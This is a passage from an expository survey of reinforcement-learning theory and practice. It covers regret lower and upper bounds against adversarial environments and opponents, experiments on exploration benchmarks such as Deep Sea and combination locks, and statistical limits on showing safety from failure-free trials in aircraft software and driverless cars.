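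Hindsight can also mislead when the adversary reacts to earlier trials. Suppose a competitor always matches a shop's price from the day before. Given the competitor's low prices, undercutting looks like the best policy, but if the shop had kept its price high, the competitor's would have stayed high too. *Policy regret* accounts for this by comparing the agent's earnings with what the reference policy would have earned if the adversary had responded to it. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) describes low policy regret as hard to achieve in general, but gives algorithms whose policy regret grows as √T when the opponent's responses have a certain structure. For opponents with a longer memory, the bound depends on the smallest positive probability of visiting a state, and it is unknown whether this dependence is necessary.

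### Changing rewards: the √(KT) bound

Suppose the agent has K actions, and before each of T trials the adversary assigns every action a reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the reward of the action it takes. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) study this problem in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* without statistical assumptions about the rewards. In the worst case, every agent's regret is at least of order √(KT).

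An adversary that sets the rewards at random is enough for the proof. It secretly picks a favoured action j, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, while every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. By Yao's principle, we need to consider only deterministic agents.

Let N_j be the number of times the agent takes action j. In a reference environment where every action pays half the time, the expected values E₀[N_j] add up to T, so they average T/K. As on the worn lock, the records in this environment and in the one that favours j have a divergence of about 2ε²E₀[N_j]. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any event's probability to the square root of half the divergence. The same limit applies to the expected fraction of trials spent on action j:

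$$\frac{E_j[N_j]}{T} \;\le\; \frac{E_0[N_j]}{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{E_0[N_j]}.$$

Averaged over all j, the right side is at most 1/K + ε√(T/K). Each trial spent on another action costs ε on average, and the best action in hindsight earns at least as much as the favoured one. The average regret is therefore at least

$$\varepsilon T\left(1 - \frac1K - \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac TK}\right).$$

The adversary's best choice is ε = ½(1 − 1/K)√(K/T), which gives

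$$\frac14\left(1-\frac1K\right)^2\sqrt{KT}.$$

For 10 actions and 10,000 trials, this lower bound is about 64. Lattimore and Szepesvári used duality to prove an upper bound of 447, about seven times as large.

EXP3, the algorithm of Auer and colleagues, has an expected regret of order at most √(KT ln K). It gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the action's estimated total reward, and picks actions at random according to these weights. It receives only the chosen action's reward on each trial, so it divides that reward by the probability with which it chose the action, which makes the estimates right on average. For example, it multiplies the reward by ten if it chose the action with probability 10%.

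These estimates can vary a lot. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* that EXP3's regret can grow in proportion to T with constant probability, even though its expected regret is low. Two variants, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX, control the estimates and keep regret on the order of √(KT ln(K/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. The INF algorithm removes the logarithmic factor from the expected regret.

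The adversary in the lower-bound proof only generates random rewards, so regret grows no faster with deliberately chosen rewards than with random ones. This remains roughly true in MDPs if only the rewards change. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites an algorithm with regret of order √(H³S²AT) for unknown but fixed transitions.

### Changing transitions: a new combination lock each time

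Tian and colleagues prove that regret can become exponential in H if the effects of actions can change too. Their proof uses a combination lock that the adversary rebuilds before every trial.

The agent moves through H layers, each with two states labelled 0 and 1. One state in each layer lies on the right path, and a single wrong action takes the agent off the path for the rest of the trial. Two strings of H bits describe the lock:

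- Y decides which state in each layer is on the path. The adversary redraws it at random before each trial.
- X decides the right actions and never changes. In layer h, the right action is x_h in state 0 and the opposite in state 1.

A policy that always follows X receives a reward with probability 1/2 at the end of the trial. For any other sequence of choices, the probability is 1/2 − ε.

If Y stayed the same, this would be an ordinary MDP with about 2H states, and the agent could learn it in a polynomial number of trials. But with a new Y each time, both labels are equally likely in every layer whatever the agent does, so they don't reveal whether it is still on the path. Only the final reward gives any information, and each trial tests one of the 2^H possible strings X. The problem is therefore as hard as a bandit with K = 2^H actions, and regret is at least of order

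$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H T},\; T\right\}.$$

With H = 20, regret grows in proportion to T for about the first million trials.

An opponent in a game can produce these changes. In a *Markov game*, the next state and the reward depend on the actions of two players. The opponent can rebuild the lock with four actions per state, one for each way of connecting the agent's two actions to the two next states. The rules of the game stay fixed, and the agent sees the states and its rewards but not the opponent's actions.

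### How much the agent knows about its opponent

The lower bound on regret can remain exponential even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove this for an opponent that picks one of H Markov policies at random before each trial. A *Markov policy* chooses actions based only on the current state and step. The regret relative to the best fixed Markov policy is at least of order min{T, 2^H}/H.

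Some games take exponentially many trials to learn, even against an opponent that never changes its policy. The proof uses opponents that imitate problems with a hidden state, because some of those problems take exponentially many trials to learn. On every second step, the opponent's action alone determines what the agent sees next. If the opponent remembers the whole trial so far, it can produce each observation with the same probability as in the hidden-state problem. The agent learns nothing more from seeing the opponent's action, because that action is the same thing as the next observation.

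Low regret becomes possible if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each trial. The agent can then estimate how well each of its own policies would have done against that opponent, even those it didn't use. The algorithm OP-EXP3 treats each policy as an action and updates all their weights after every trial, so its regret bound depends on the number of policies only through the logarithm. With two states, two actions and 20 steps, there are 2^40 (about a trillion) deterministic Markov policies, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 28.

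Even this information isn't enough if the reference policy may depend on the history of the trial. Suppose the agent and the opponent each choose a bit at every one of 20 steps, and the agent gets a reward only if their last bits match. The opponent chooses its bits at random in every trial, so no agent can expect to match more than half the time. But over 1,000 trials, the opponent's first 19 bits are different in almost every trial. A policy chosen in hindsight can map each of these sequences to the bit that followed it, and so match nearly every time. Every agent's expected regret is therefore about 500.

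The following table sets the results side by side, without constant or logarithmic factors. (The papers count states and actions somewhat differently.)

| What the agent sees | Reference | Regret over T trials |
|---|---|---|
| States and its own rewards | Best fixed policy | At least min{√(2^H T), T} |
| Also the opponent's actions | Best fixed Markov policy | At least min{T, 2^H}/H |
| Also the opponent's policy, after each trial | Best fixed Markov policy | At most √(H⁴S²AT) |
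| Also the opponent's policy, after each trial | Best history-dependent policy | At least min{T, 2^H} |
| States and its own rewards | Guaranteed value of the game | At most √(H³S²AT) |

Liu, Wang and Jin also give an algorithm that competes with history-dependent policies when the opponent uses only a few policies. But even if the agent knows the game and the opponent chooses from a small known set of Markov policies, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve polynomial, sublinear regret unless NP ⊆ BPP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

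### Guaranteeing a value is easier

The last row of the table uses a weaker reference, the value of the game, which the agent can guarantee whatever its opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is zero, and the agent can guarantee it by choosing uniformly at random. Liu, Wang and Jin consider an opponent that plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. Always playing paper would have earned T/2, while random play earns about zero.

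The agent has to discover and exploit what its opponent is doing to match the best policy in hindsight. It can secure the game's value just by preparing for the worst-case opponent, since any other opponent can only help it. In the rebuilt combination lock, for example, the opponent could lead the agent off the path in every trial, so the game's value is the lower reward probability of 1/2 − ε. Even an agent that acts at random has no regret relative to that value.

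In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) show that an agent can secure the value in polynomial time if it sees the opponent's actions. They also suggest treating an environment as an opponent when the probabilities of its behaviours are unknown.

Their algorithm starts with an optimistic model. In each state, the model assumes that every pair of actions, one by the agent and one by the opponent, gives the largest possible reward, R_max, and leads to an imaginary state that gives R_max forever. Once the agent has seen a pair often enough in a state, the algorithm replaces the assumptions for that pair and state with what it observed. It always follows the policy with the best guaranteed reward in its current model.

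The agent plans in blocks of H steps, where H is long enough for the best policy's average reward to come close to its long-run value. Let p be the chance that the agent and its opponent play an unfamiliar pair during a block. The model and the real game differ only after such a pair, by at most R_max, and the optimistic model promises at least the value of the real game. The agent's expected average reward in the block is therefore at least

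$$\text{value} - p \cdot R_{\max}.$$

If the agent is unlikely to reach an unfamiliar pair, it already earns almost the full value. If it is likely to reach one, it soon learns something new, which can happen only a limited number of times. The agent can't control which case occurs, but the opponent can prevent learning only by staying with familiar pairs, and then the agent gets its guaranteed reward. Estimation errors in the familiar part of the model add a small further loss. Brafman and Tennenholtz believed that an opponent might be able to stop Explicit-Explore-or-Exploit from learning by frustrating its exploration.

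With probability at least 1 − δ, R-max comes within 2ε of the best guaranteed value in a number of steps polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ. That number can still be very large, because one term in the proof requires (4SH·R_max/ε)³ observations of each pair of actions in each state. For S = 10, H = 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can return to the states it needs to study, so it doesn't cover environments with traps.

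If the opponent's actions are hidden, the agent can't learn the transitions, because it never knows which pair of actions led to the next state. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem with an algorithm that estimates only the value of each state and uses a bandit method to choose actions in each state. Its regret relative to the value of the game grows as T^(2/3), and the bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has.

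Liu, Luo and colleagues explain why algorithms of this kind have trouble reaching √T. Suppose a state's loss is 0 in the first 990,000 of a million trials and 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of the loss never exceeds 0.01, so the estimates passed back to earlier steps total at most 100 over those last 10,000 trials, while the real loss totals 10,000. Giving recent trials more weight corrects the average sooner but makes it noisier.

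Their algorithm achieves √T regret by keeping a set of up to (HT + 1)^S candidate value tables and checking each for consistency across steps. With ten states, five steps and 1,000 trials, that is about 10^37 tables, so the algorithm shows how few trials are enough but isn't practical. Its regret bound also holds for a stronger reference, which considers only the policies that the opponent used. If the opponent never changes its policy, this reference is the best response to that policy.

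### The decision-estimation coefficient

Each bound so far relies on a special construction. The *decision-estimation coefficient* is a single measure for many kinds of problem. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced it for environments that don't change, and described it as the value of a game between the agent and a worst-case model.

Let M̄ be a reference model, which can be thought of as the agent's current guess about its environment. The agent chooses a distribution p over decisions, such as codes or policies, and nature chooses a model M from the class. The coefficient is

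$$\min_p \max_M \; E_{\pi \sim p}\left[\text{regret of } \pi \text{ in } M \;-\; \gamma \cdot D^2\big(M(\pi), \bar M(\pi)\big)\right].$$

D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the outcomes that the two models predict for decision π. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. γ sets how much regret the agent may incur for a given amount of information. A small coefficient means that decisions with high regret also give the agent clear evidence that its guess is wrong.

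On the lock with N codes, let the reference model be a lock that no code opens. An agent that picks a code uniformly at random has an expected regret of 1 − 1/N. With probability 1/N it enters the right code and sees an outcome that the reference model rules out. The coefficient for this reference model is therefore

$$1 - \frac{1 + 2\gamma}{N}$$

until it reaches zero. For N = 1,000 it is still 0.80 at γ = 100, because the agent nearly always fails without learning much.

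In a changing environment, the adversary can draw a new model from the same distribution before each trial. The agent's data then has the same distribution as if it came from a single model, the average of the models the adversary draws from. Foster and colleagues show that the coefficient must therefore cover every mixture of models in the class, as well as the models themselves.

This makes no difference for bandits, because the average of several lists of expected rewards is another list of expected rewards. But a mixture of MDPs is usually not an MDP. Each combination lock that Tian and colleagues use is easy to learn on its own, but the labels are useless in the mixture. The coefficient is exponentially larger for mixtures of MDPs than for single MDPs, which agrees with the lower bounds of Liu, Wang and Jin.

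Foster and colleagues prove both upper and lower bounds on regret. With high probability, their algorithm ExO⁺ has regret of at most about T times the coefficient for mixtures, where γ is chosen to make this product about equal to γ times the logarithm of the number of decisions. For a bandit with K actions, the coefficient is of order K/γ. Setting TK/γ equal to γ ln K gives γ = √(KT/ln K) and regret of order √(KT ln K), which matches EXP3's guarantee.

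The lower bound uses a "localised" coefficient, which considers only models close to the reference model. It covers algorithms whose regret isn't too likely to far exceed its typical level. Together, the bounds imply that sublinear expected regret is possible exactly when the coefficient for mixtures shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/γ. The theorems assume a finite number of decisions and count only trials, not the computation ExO⁺ needs to solve a minimax problem over the whole class of models before each one.

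## Experiments on how many trials learners need

A learner may need many more trials than a minimax lower bound because it explores badly, or far fewer because its environment is easier than the worst case. Researchers have measured the first gap with tasks designed to be hard, and the second with ordinary benchmark games.

### Deep Sea

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes a task called Deep Sea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, but an agent that moves right at all N steps receives a reward of 1. Each cell has two actions, and the one that leads right varies from cell to cell, so the agent has to find out which it is.

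An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 2^(−N), or about once in 10^15 trials for N = 50. However, an agent can see which cell it is in, so Deep Sea resembles the lock that displays the position of the first mistake. An agent that knows where the reward is fails at most once for each of the N cells on the rewarded path. If the layout is random, its first guess in each of these cells is wrong half the time, whatever method it uses. The lowest expected number of trials an agent can guarantee is therefore N/2 + 1, or 26 for N = 50. An agent that doesn't know where the reward is can try at least one new action in every trial and so find the reward within N(N + 1) trials, or 2,550 for N = 50.

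Osband and colleagues tested three algorithms that use neural networks, on grids of sizes 10 to 50, with 10,000 trials each. DQN estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, with an occasional random action. A2C shifts its action probabilities toward actions that did better than expected. Only the third, Bootstrapped DQN, succeeded on large grids. It keeps several different estimates of the action values, picks one at random before each trial and follows it until the trial ends. If that estimate is optimistic about a distant cell, the agent goes there instead of turning off at random after a few steps.

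*Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, for N = 10, Bootstrapped DQN failed 169 times in 10,000 trials, far more than the minimax average of five. A2C and DQN failed every time, whereas an agent choosing uniformly at random would have succeeded about ten times. They did worse than chance because the small penalty for moving right led them to avoid it. Their total penalties imply that A2C moved right in only about 9% of steps and DQN in about 21%.

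Other methods differ in how their number of trials grows with N. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) studies RLSVI, which adds random noise to its data before each trial and then acts on the resulting value estimates. Regret bounds suggest that its learning time grows as N⁵, compared with N⁷ for an older algorithm, UCRL2. In experiments that used a separate value for each action in each cell, learning times roughly matched these rates. A third algorithm, PSRL, seemed to do better than its bound of N⁵. When RLSVI learned weights for features that could represent the right values, its learning time grew as about N².

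Two later papers report still slower growth. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, uses one network instead of several and measures growth of about N^1.45 on grids up to size 50. At that rate, doubling the grid from 25 to 50 multiplies the trials by 2.7, compared with 34 million for random exploration. *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024) reports linear growth up to size 120 for the HyperAgent algorithm. No method can improve on linear growth, because the minimax number is N/2 + 1.

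Good performance on the standard Deep Sea grid doesn't always carry over to small variations. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) found that Bootstrapped DQN did much worse on a version with random effects.

### Combination locks with hidden states

The "diabolical combination lock" in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is harder. Each of its H steps has two good states, and in each state one of ten actions is right. The right action leads at random to one of the next step's two good states, and any other action leads to a dead end for the rest of the trial. The right action at the last step gives a reward of 1, but a mistake gives 0.1 half the time, which makes mistakes attractive. The agent sees only a long list of numbers that mixes its state and the step with noise.

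With 100 steps, random actions succeed with probability 10^(−100). A memorised sequence of actions succeeds with probability at most about 2^(−90), because the two good states have different right actions at about 90 of the 100 steps. Neither number is a lower bound on learning, because an agent that could recognise the states would fail at most 1,800 times. Each failure would rule out one of nine wrong actions in one of 200 good states.

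The experiments allowed each algorithm 10 million trials and counted a lock as solved if the agent reached half the best possible reward.

| Algorithm | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| PCID | None |
| A2C, PPO | 3 steps |
| A2C or PPO with a novelty bonus | 25 steps |
| HOMER | 100 steps, the longest tested |

PPO, like A2C, improves its action probabilities directly and explores by sampling from them. The novelty bonus, RND, gives the agent extra reward for observations unlike those it has seen before. HOMER learns which observations come from the same kind of state, then learns how to reach each kind. PCID also has a proven guarantee, but this lock violates its assumptions, and in practice it couldn't tell the two good states apart.

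HOMER's success also depends on the class of environments. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) added distracting signals to the observations, and HOMER then failed on a lock with only five steps. Another algorithm, PPE, provably solves that task.

A novelty bonus may also lose its effect too early. In *PC-PG* (2020), the agent's first action takes it to one of two locks, and it has to explore both to find the better reward. PPO solved this task only when it was two steps long. With the bonus, PPO explored one lock to the end but found the best reward in only about half its runs. The PC-PG algorithm succeeded in every run. Researchers still use this type of lock to test exploration, for example in *ReversedQ* (2026), where the worse lock gives a reward of 0.25 and the better one gives 1.

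Trial counts in such papers are hard to compare because the criteria for success differ. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) requires an average reward of 1 at five policy updates in a row, instead of half the best reward. On a lock with 100 steps, the agent collects 5,000 trials between updates, so this confirmation alone takes about 20,000 trials.

### Limits on one kind of method

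Other agents solve these tasks, so the failures of A2C, DQN and PPO show a limit of their exploration methods. A lower bound that applies only to certain methods can describe this kind of limit exactly, and *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2023) proves one for a large class that includes common model-free methods and planning by tree search. Any method in the class that makes far fewer than 2^H calls to the environment recommends a suboptimal policy with probability at least 1/3 on some problem in the paper's family of problems.

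In these problems, the agent enters one of two parts at random at the start of each trial. In the first part, the agent has no control but often ends up in the rewarding state, so it soon learns what that state looks like. In the second part, the agent's actions determine which of exponentially many final states it reaches. Methods in the class can't use what they learned about the goal to guide their search there, but Pinon and colleagues' own method can. It learns from random trials which action the agent took on the way to each final state, then uses this to find the actions that lead to the goal. It provably needs only a polynomial number of trials.

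In the experiments, the method with a goal had 1,000 trials, while the model-free methods PPO and fitted Q-iteration had 50,000 each. The model-free methods soon failed as H increased, but the method with a goal kept working on much longer problems.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, found that several popular designs for agents built from language models also struggled with simple tasks that require exploration. They had language models carry out the steps of PSRL. One model writes a description of what the agent has learned and what remains uncertain. A second generates a specific environment that fits the description, and a third acts as if that environment were real until the trial ends. In the word game Wordle, for example, the generated environment is a guess at the secret word.

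This agent explored considerably better, but only with a capable enough model. In one task with random transitions, its regret grew linearly when it used GPT-4o but was about as low as ordinary PSRL's when it used o1-mini. Performance still declined in larger environments of this type. Both models date from 2024, and Arumugam and Griffiths expected better models to improve the results.

### Are worst cases representative?

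Deep Sea and the combination locks were designed to be hard, so they may reveal little about ordinary tasks. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tested how well several bounds predict the performance of PPO and DQN on 155 tasks. These came from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen (a set of generated video games) and 33 small grid worlds. All were deterministic, with 3 to 18 actions and 10 to 200 steps per trial.

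To calculate the bounds, Laidlaw and colleagues used a program to list every state of each task, up to tens of millions, along with the effect and reward of every action. They then ran PPO and DQN for five million steps on each task and measured how many steps each algorithm needed for a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy.

By the counting argument for a tree of action sequences, the worst-case number is almost exactly H·A^H/2. As a prediction for these tasks, it was nearly useless:

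| Bound on the number of steps | Rank correlation with PPO's steps | Typical factor of error | Correct predictions of PPO's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case: H·A^H/2 | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length: H·L | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window: H²·A^W | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Systematic exploration: S·A·H | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon: H²·A^h | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

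(L is the number of random trials it takes to try every action in every state with probability 1/2. W is the number of steps ahead whose rewards the agent has to consider.)

PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 tasks, so always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time. The worst-case bound predicted PPO's success or failure correctly only 63% of the time. DQN succeeded in 117 tasks, and the bound was right about it 76% of the time, no better than always predicting success. The bound for systematic exploration was close to the number of trials needed but ranked the tasks badly, because PPO and DQN explore at random.

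The *effective horizon*, h, did best. Laidlaw and colleagues define it with a simple algorithm called GORP, which chooses its actions one step at a time:

1. For every possible sequence of the next k actions, GORP runs m trials in which it plays that sequence and then acts at random until the trial ends.
2. It finds the sequence with the highest average reward and keeps the first action of that sequence.
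3. It moves on to the next step and repeats the process.

This takes H²·A^k·m steps in total. For the k and m that solve the task in the fewest steps, writing A^k·m as A^h gives h = k + log_A m. If only one sequence of actions gives a reward, h is about as large as H. But if a lock gives a reward of 1 at the end for each correct digit before the first mistake, h is small and hardly grows with H, because even an agent that continues at random gets more reward on average after a correct digit than after a wrong one.

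Many of the benchmark tasks resemble this second lock. In 104 of the 155, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it acted randomly afterward. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51.

In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, for example, there are three actions per step and the worst-case bound is about 10^25 steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the bound to about 180 million. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even this bound was more than 100 times too high.

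Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment, which a learner doesn't have. The effective horizon is defined only for deterministic tasks with a finite set of actions, and it ignores generalisation, the ability to use what worked in one state in similar states. Its predictions were also less accurate when Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in the number of steps was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

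The results confirm that the worst-case bound is a poor predictor of how many steps learners need on typical benchmarks. They are still consistent with the bound, which applies to the hardest tasks in a class and not to every task. Refuting it would require an algorithm that solves every 50-step task with three actions in far fewer than 10^25 total steps, and Freeway is only one task. An agent that makes a million trials can find the reward in at most one in 7 × 10^17 of the tasks that reward only a single sequence of actions.

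Benchmark games aren't a representative sample of environments either, since people designed most of them for players who learn by practice. So the results don't show how often hard environments occur elsewhere. They do suggest checking whether random or partly correct behaviour already earns more than bad behaviour.

### A better starting distribution

Random exploration gives every action the same probability. An agent with prior knowledge, such as a model trained on earlier data, can start with a distribution that favours plausible solutions. If each sample from it is correct with probability p, the agent needs 1/p samples on average, the same as an agent that guesses at random on a lock with 1/p codes and forgets its failures. This assumes the agent can check each sample, and on a lock each check uses one trial.

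A more careful agent can't do much better than repeated sampling. At most 1/p different codes can each have probability p, so an agent that knows p can list them and try each one once. In the worst case, this takes an average of (1/p + 1)/2 trials, the same as for a lock with 1/p codes and about half as many as repeated sampling.

Prior knowledge doesn't lower the minimax bound for the original class. A distribution that makes some codes more likely must make others less likely, and if the right code has a probability of zero, sampling will never find it. The agent can guard against this by alternating between sampling from its distribution and searching systematically. It then needs at most about twice as many trials as the better of the two methods alone.

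On long tasks, even good knowledge of each step may not be enough. Suppose an agent guesses each of H actions correctly with probability r, so that it gets all of them right with probability p = r^H. In the last column, the environment reveals the first mistake, as on the chain lock.

| Chance of each correct action, r | Average trials for H = 100, feedback only at the end | Average trials for H = 100, first mistake revealed |
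|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^100 | 901 |
| 0.5 | 10^30 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 38,000 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 2 |

Better guesses make a large difference in the middle column, but for any fixed r below 1, the number of trials still grows exponentially with H.

On 82 of their tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO with a policy that had already learned from human players or from similar tasks. They recalculated the effective horizon with this pretrained policy in place of random actions, and report that it accurately predicted how much pretraining changed the number of steps PPO needed. The worst-case bound can't predict any change because it doesn't depend on the learner's initial policy.

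### Failures during training

Counting trials until success leaves out how much damage an agent does along the way. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, measured failures during training in five simulated robot tasks. The agent receives a signal when it fails, for example when a robot falls over, and no other information about danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that such an agent has to fail a few times during training, since it can learn about danger only from its failures. (The trap theorems reach a similar conclusion for permanent mistakes.)

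Bharadhwaj and colleagues train a "safety critic", a network designed to overestimate the chance of failure. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy, and the critic estimates that action's chance of failure. If the estimate is too high, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. They report failure rates up to 50% lower than those of earlier safe-exploration methods, with competitive performance on the tasks.

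They also prove an upper bound on the chance of failure after each policy update, but it can easily be too high to be useful. One term in it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where κ limits how much the policy may change in one update, γ is the discount factor, and c is the largest average effect that the new policy's actions can have on the chance of failure in any state. With γ = 0.99 and κ = c = 0.01, this term is 14, although a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only if the updates are much smaller or the critic's overestimate is large enough to cancel the term.

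The simulator starts a new trial after each failure, so halving the failure rate halves the damage. Over 1,000 trials, reducing a robot's fall rate from 2% to 1% prevents ten falls on average. If a single fall destroyed the robot, it would almost certainly not survive 1,000 trials at either rate.

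## Failure-free trials as evidence of safety

If a single fall would destroy a robot, its fall rate must be very low, and someone has to check that rate before relying on the robot. Suppose the robot has stopped learning and completes n simulated trials without falling. We want to know what we can infer from this about q, its chance of falling in a single trial.

### The rule of three

If trials are independent, a system with failure rate q gets through n of them without failure with probability (1 − q)^n. A tester who wants to pass such a system with probability at most δ therefore needs

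$$(1-q)^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-q)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q}.$$

For q = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is 2,995 trials. Since ln 20 is almost 3, n failure-free trials rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

No other way of analyzing the record can improve on this. A perfect system always produces a failure-free record, so any rule that passes perfect systems also passes a system with failure rate q with probability at least (1 − q)^n after n trials.

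The 95% is the probability that a system with q = 0.001 fails the test, not the probability that a system that passed is safe. If 20 teams each test such a system, one of them passes on average. A team that restarts the test after each failure will also pass eventually, even if its repairs are useless.

The test can also reject systems that meet the requirement. A system with q = 0.0005, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a failure rate of about 1/58 of the permitted rate. Testers can allow some failures, but then they need more trials, because the 95% upper limit on q rises from 3/n with no failures to about 4.7/n with one, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three.

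### What many uses demand

If the probability of failure per use is q = 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent uses is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. So 2,995 failure-free trials provide little assurance about the next 1,000 uses.

To keep the total chance of failure at 5%, the union bound requires q to be at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 clean trials, or 60 for every future use. For m uses with a permitted total risk of r, the number is

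$$n \approx \frac{m \ln(1/\delta)}{r},$$

which grows in proportion to m. Higher confidence costs much less:

| Confidence | q = 0.001 | q = 0.0001 | q = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.5% | 5,300 | 53,000 | 530,000 |
| 99.95% | 7,600 | 76,000 | 760,000 |

Dividing δ among many learning tasks added few trials because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Here, more uses lower the permitted q, and because q is in the denominator, the required number of trials grows faster.

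*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that answers a million queries a day. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the model produces one harmful answer a day on average. Ruling out a higher rate would take about three million trials without a harmful answer.

### Aircraft software

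*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that passenger aircraft have fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has several critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test a system with a 10^−9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours. With one copy running continuously, testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that the system has a failure rate this low, they would have to run it for three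 times as long without a failure.

Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives few inputs. If it receives one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 1.32 years, but flight controls process at least ten inputs per second.

Repairing faults as they appear also takes too long to reach the required reliability. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and calculated that the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs, but that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause failures most often appear first, so later repairs take longer to find and improve reliability less. In one large dataset, about a third of the faults each caused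 an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability of future failure directly. For an observer with a particular kind of prior ignorance, the chance that a system with t₀ clean hours runs for another t hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After any failure-free period, there is therefore a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free. A 95% chance of no failures in the next 1,000 hours requires 19,000 failure-free hours, compared with about 60,000 by the earlier calculation. The two methods measure slightly different things, but both require a test much longer than the period of use.

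### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If human drivers have roughly one death per 100 million miles, then by the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. If their true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, even 7 billion miles would give only about an even chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence, because the expected difference is 14 deaths, only slightly more than chance could plausibly produce.

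The mileage of driverless fleets is now close to the first number. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes during that time. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes one in San Francisco, where at least five vehicles collided, including an empty Waymo car, and one in Arizona, where a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo car. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in either.

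If both crashes count and there were no others, the 95% limit is 6.3/271.3 million, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is too high to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If neither counts, the limit is 1.1, but then a fair comparison must also exclude crashes that human drivers didn't cause.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to show a difference in their rate. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or worse, where average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With three crashes, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. This is the company's own analysis, although it publishes the data for others to check.

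A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which used a broader range of crash types, also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

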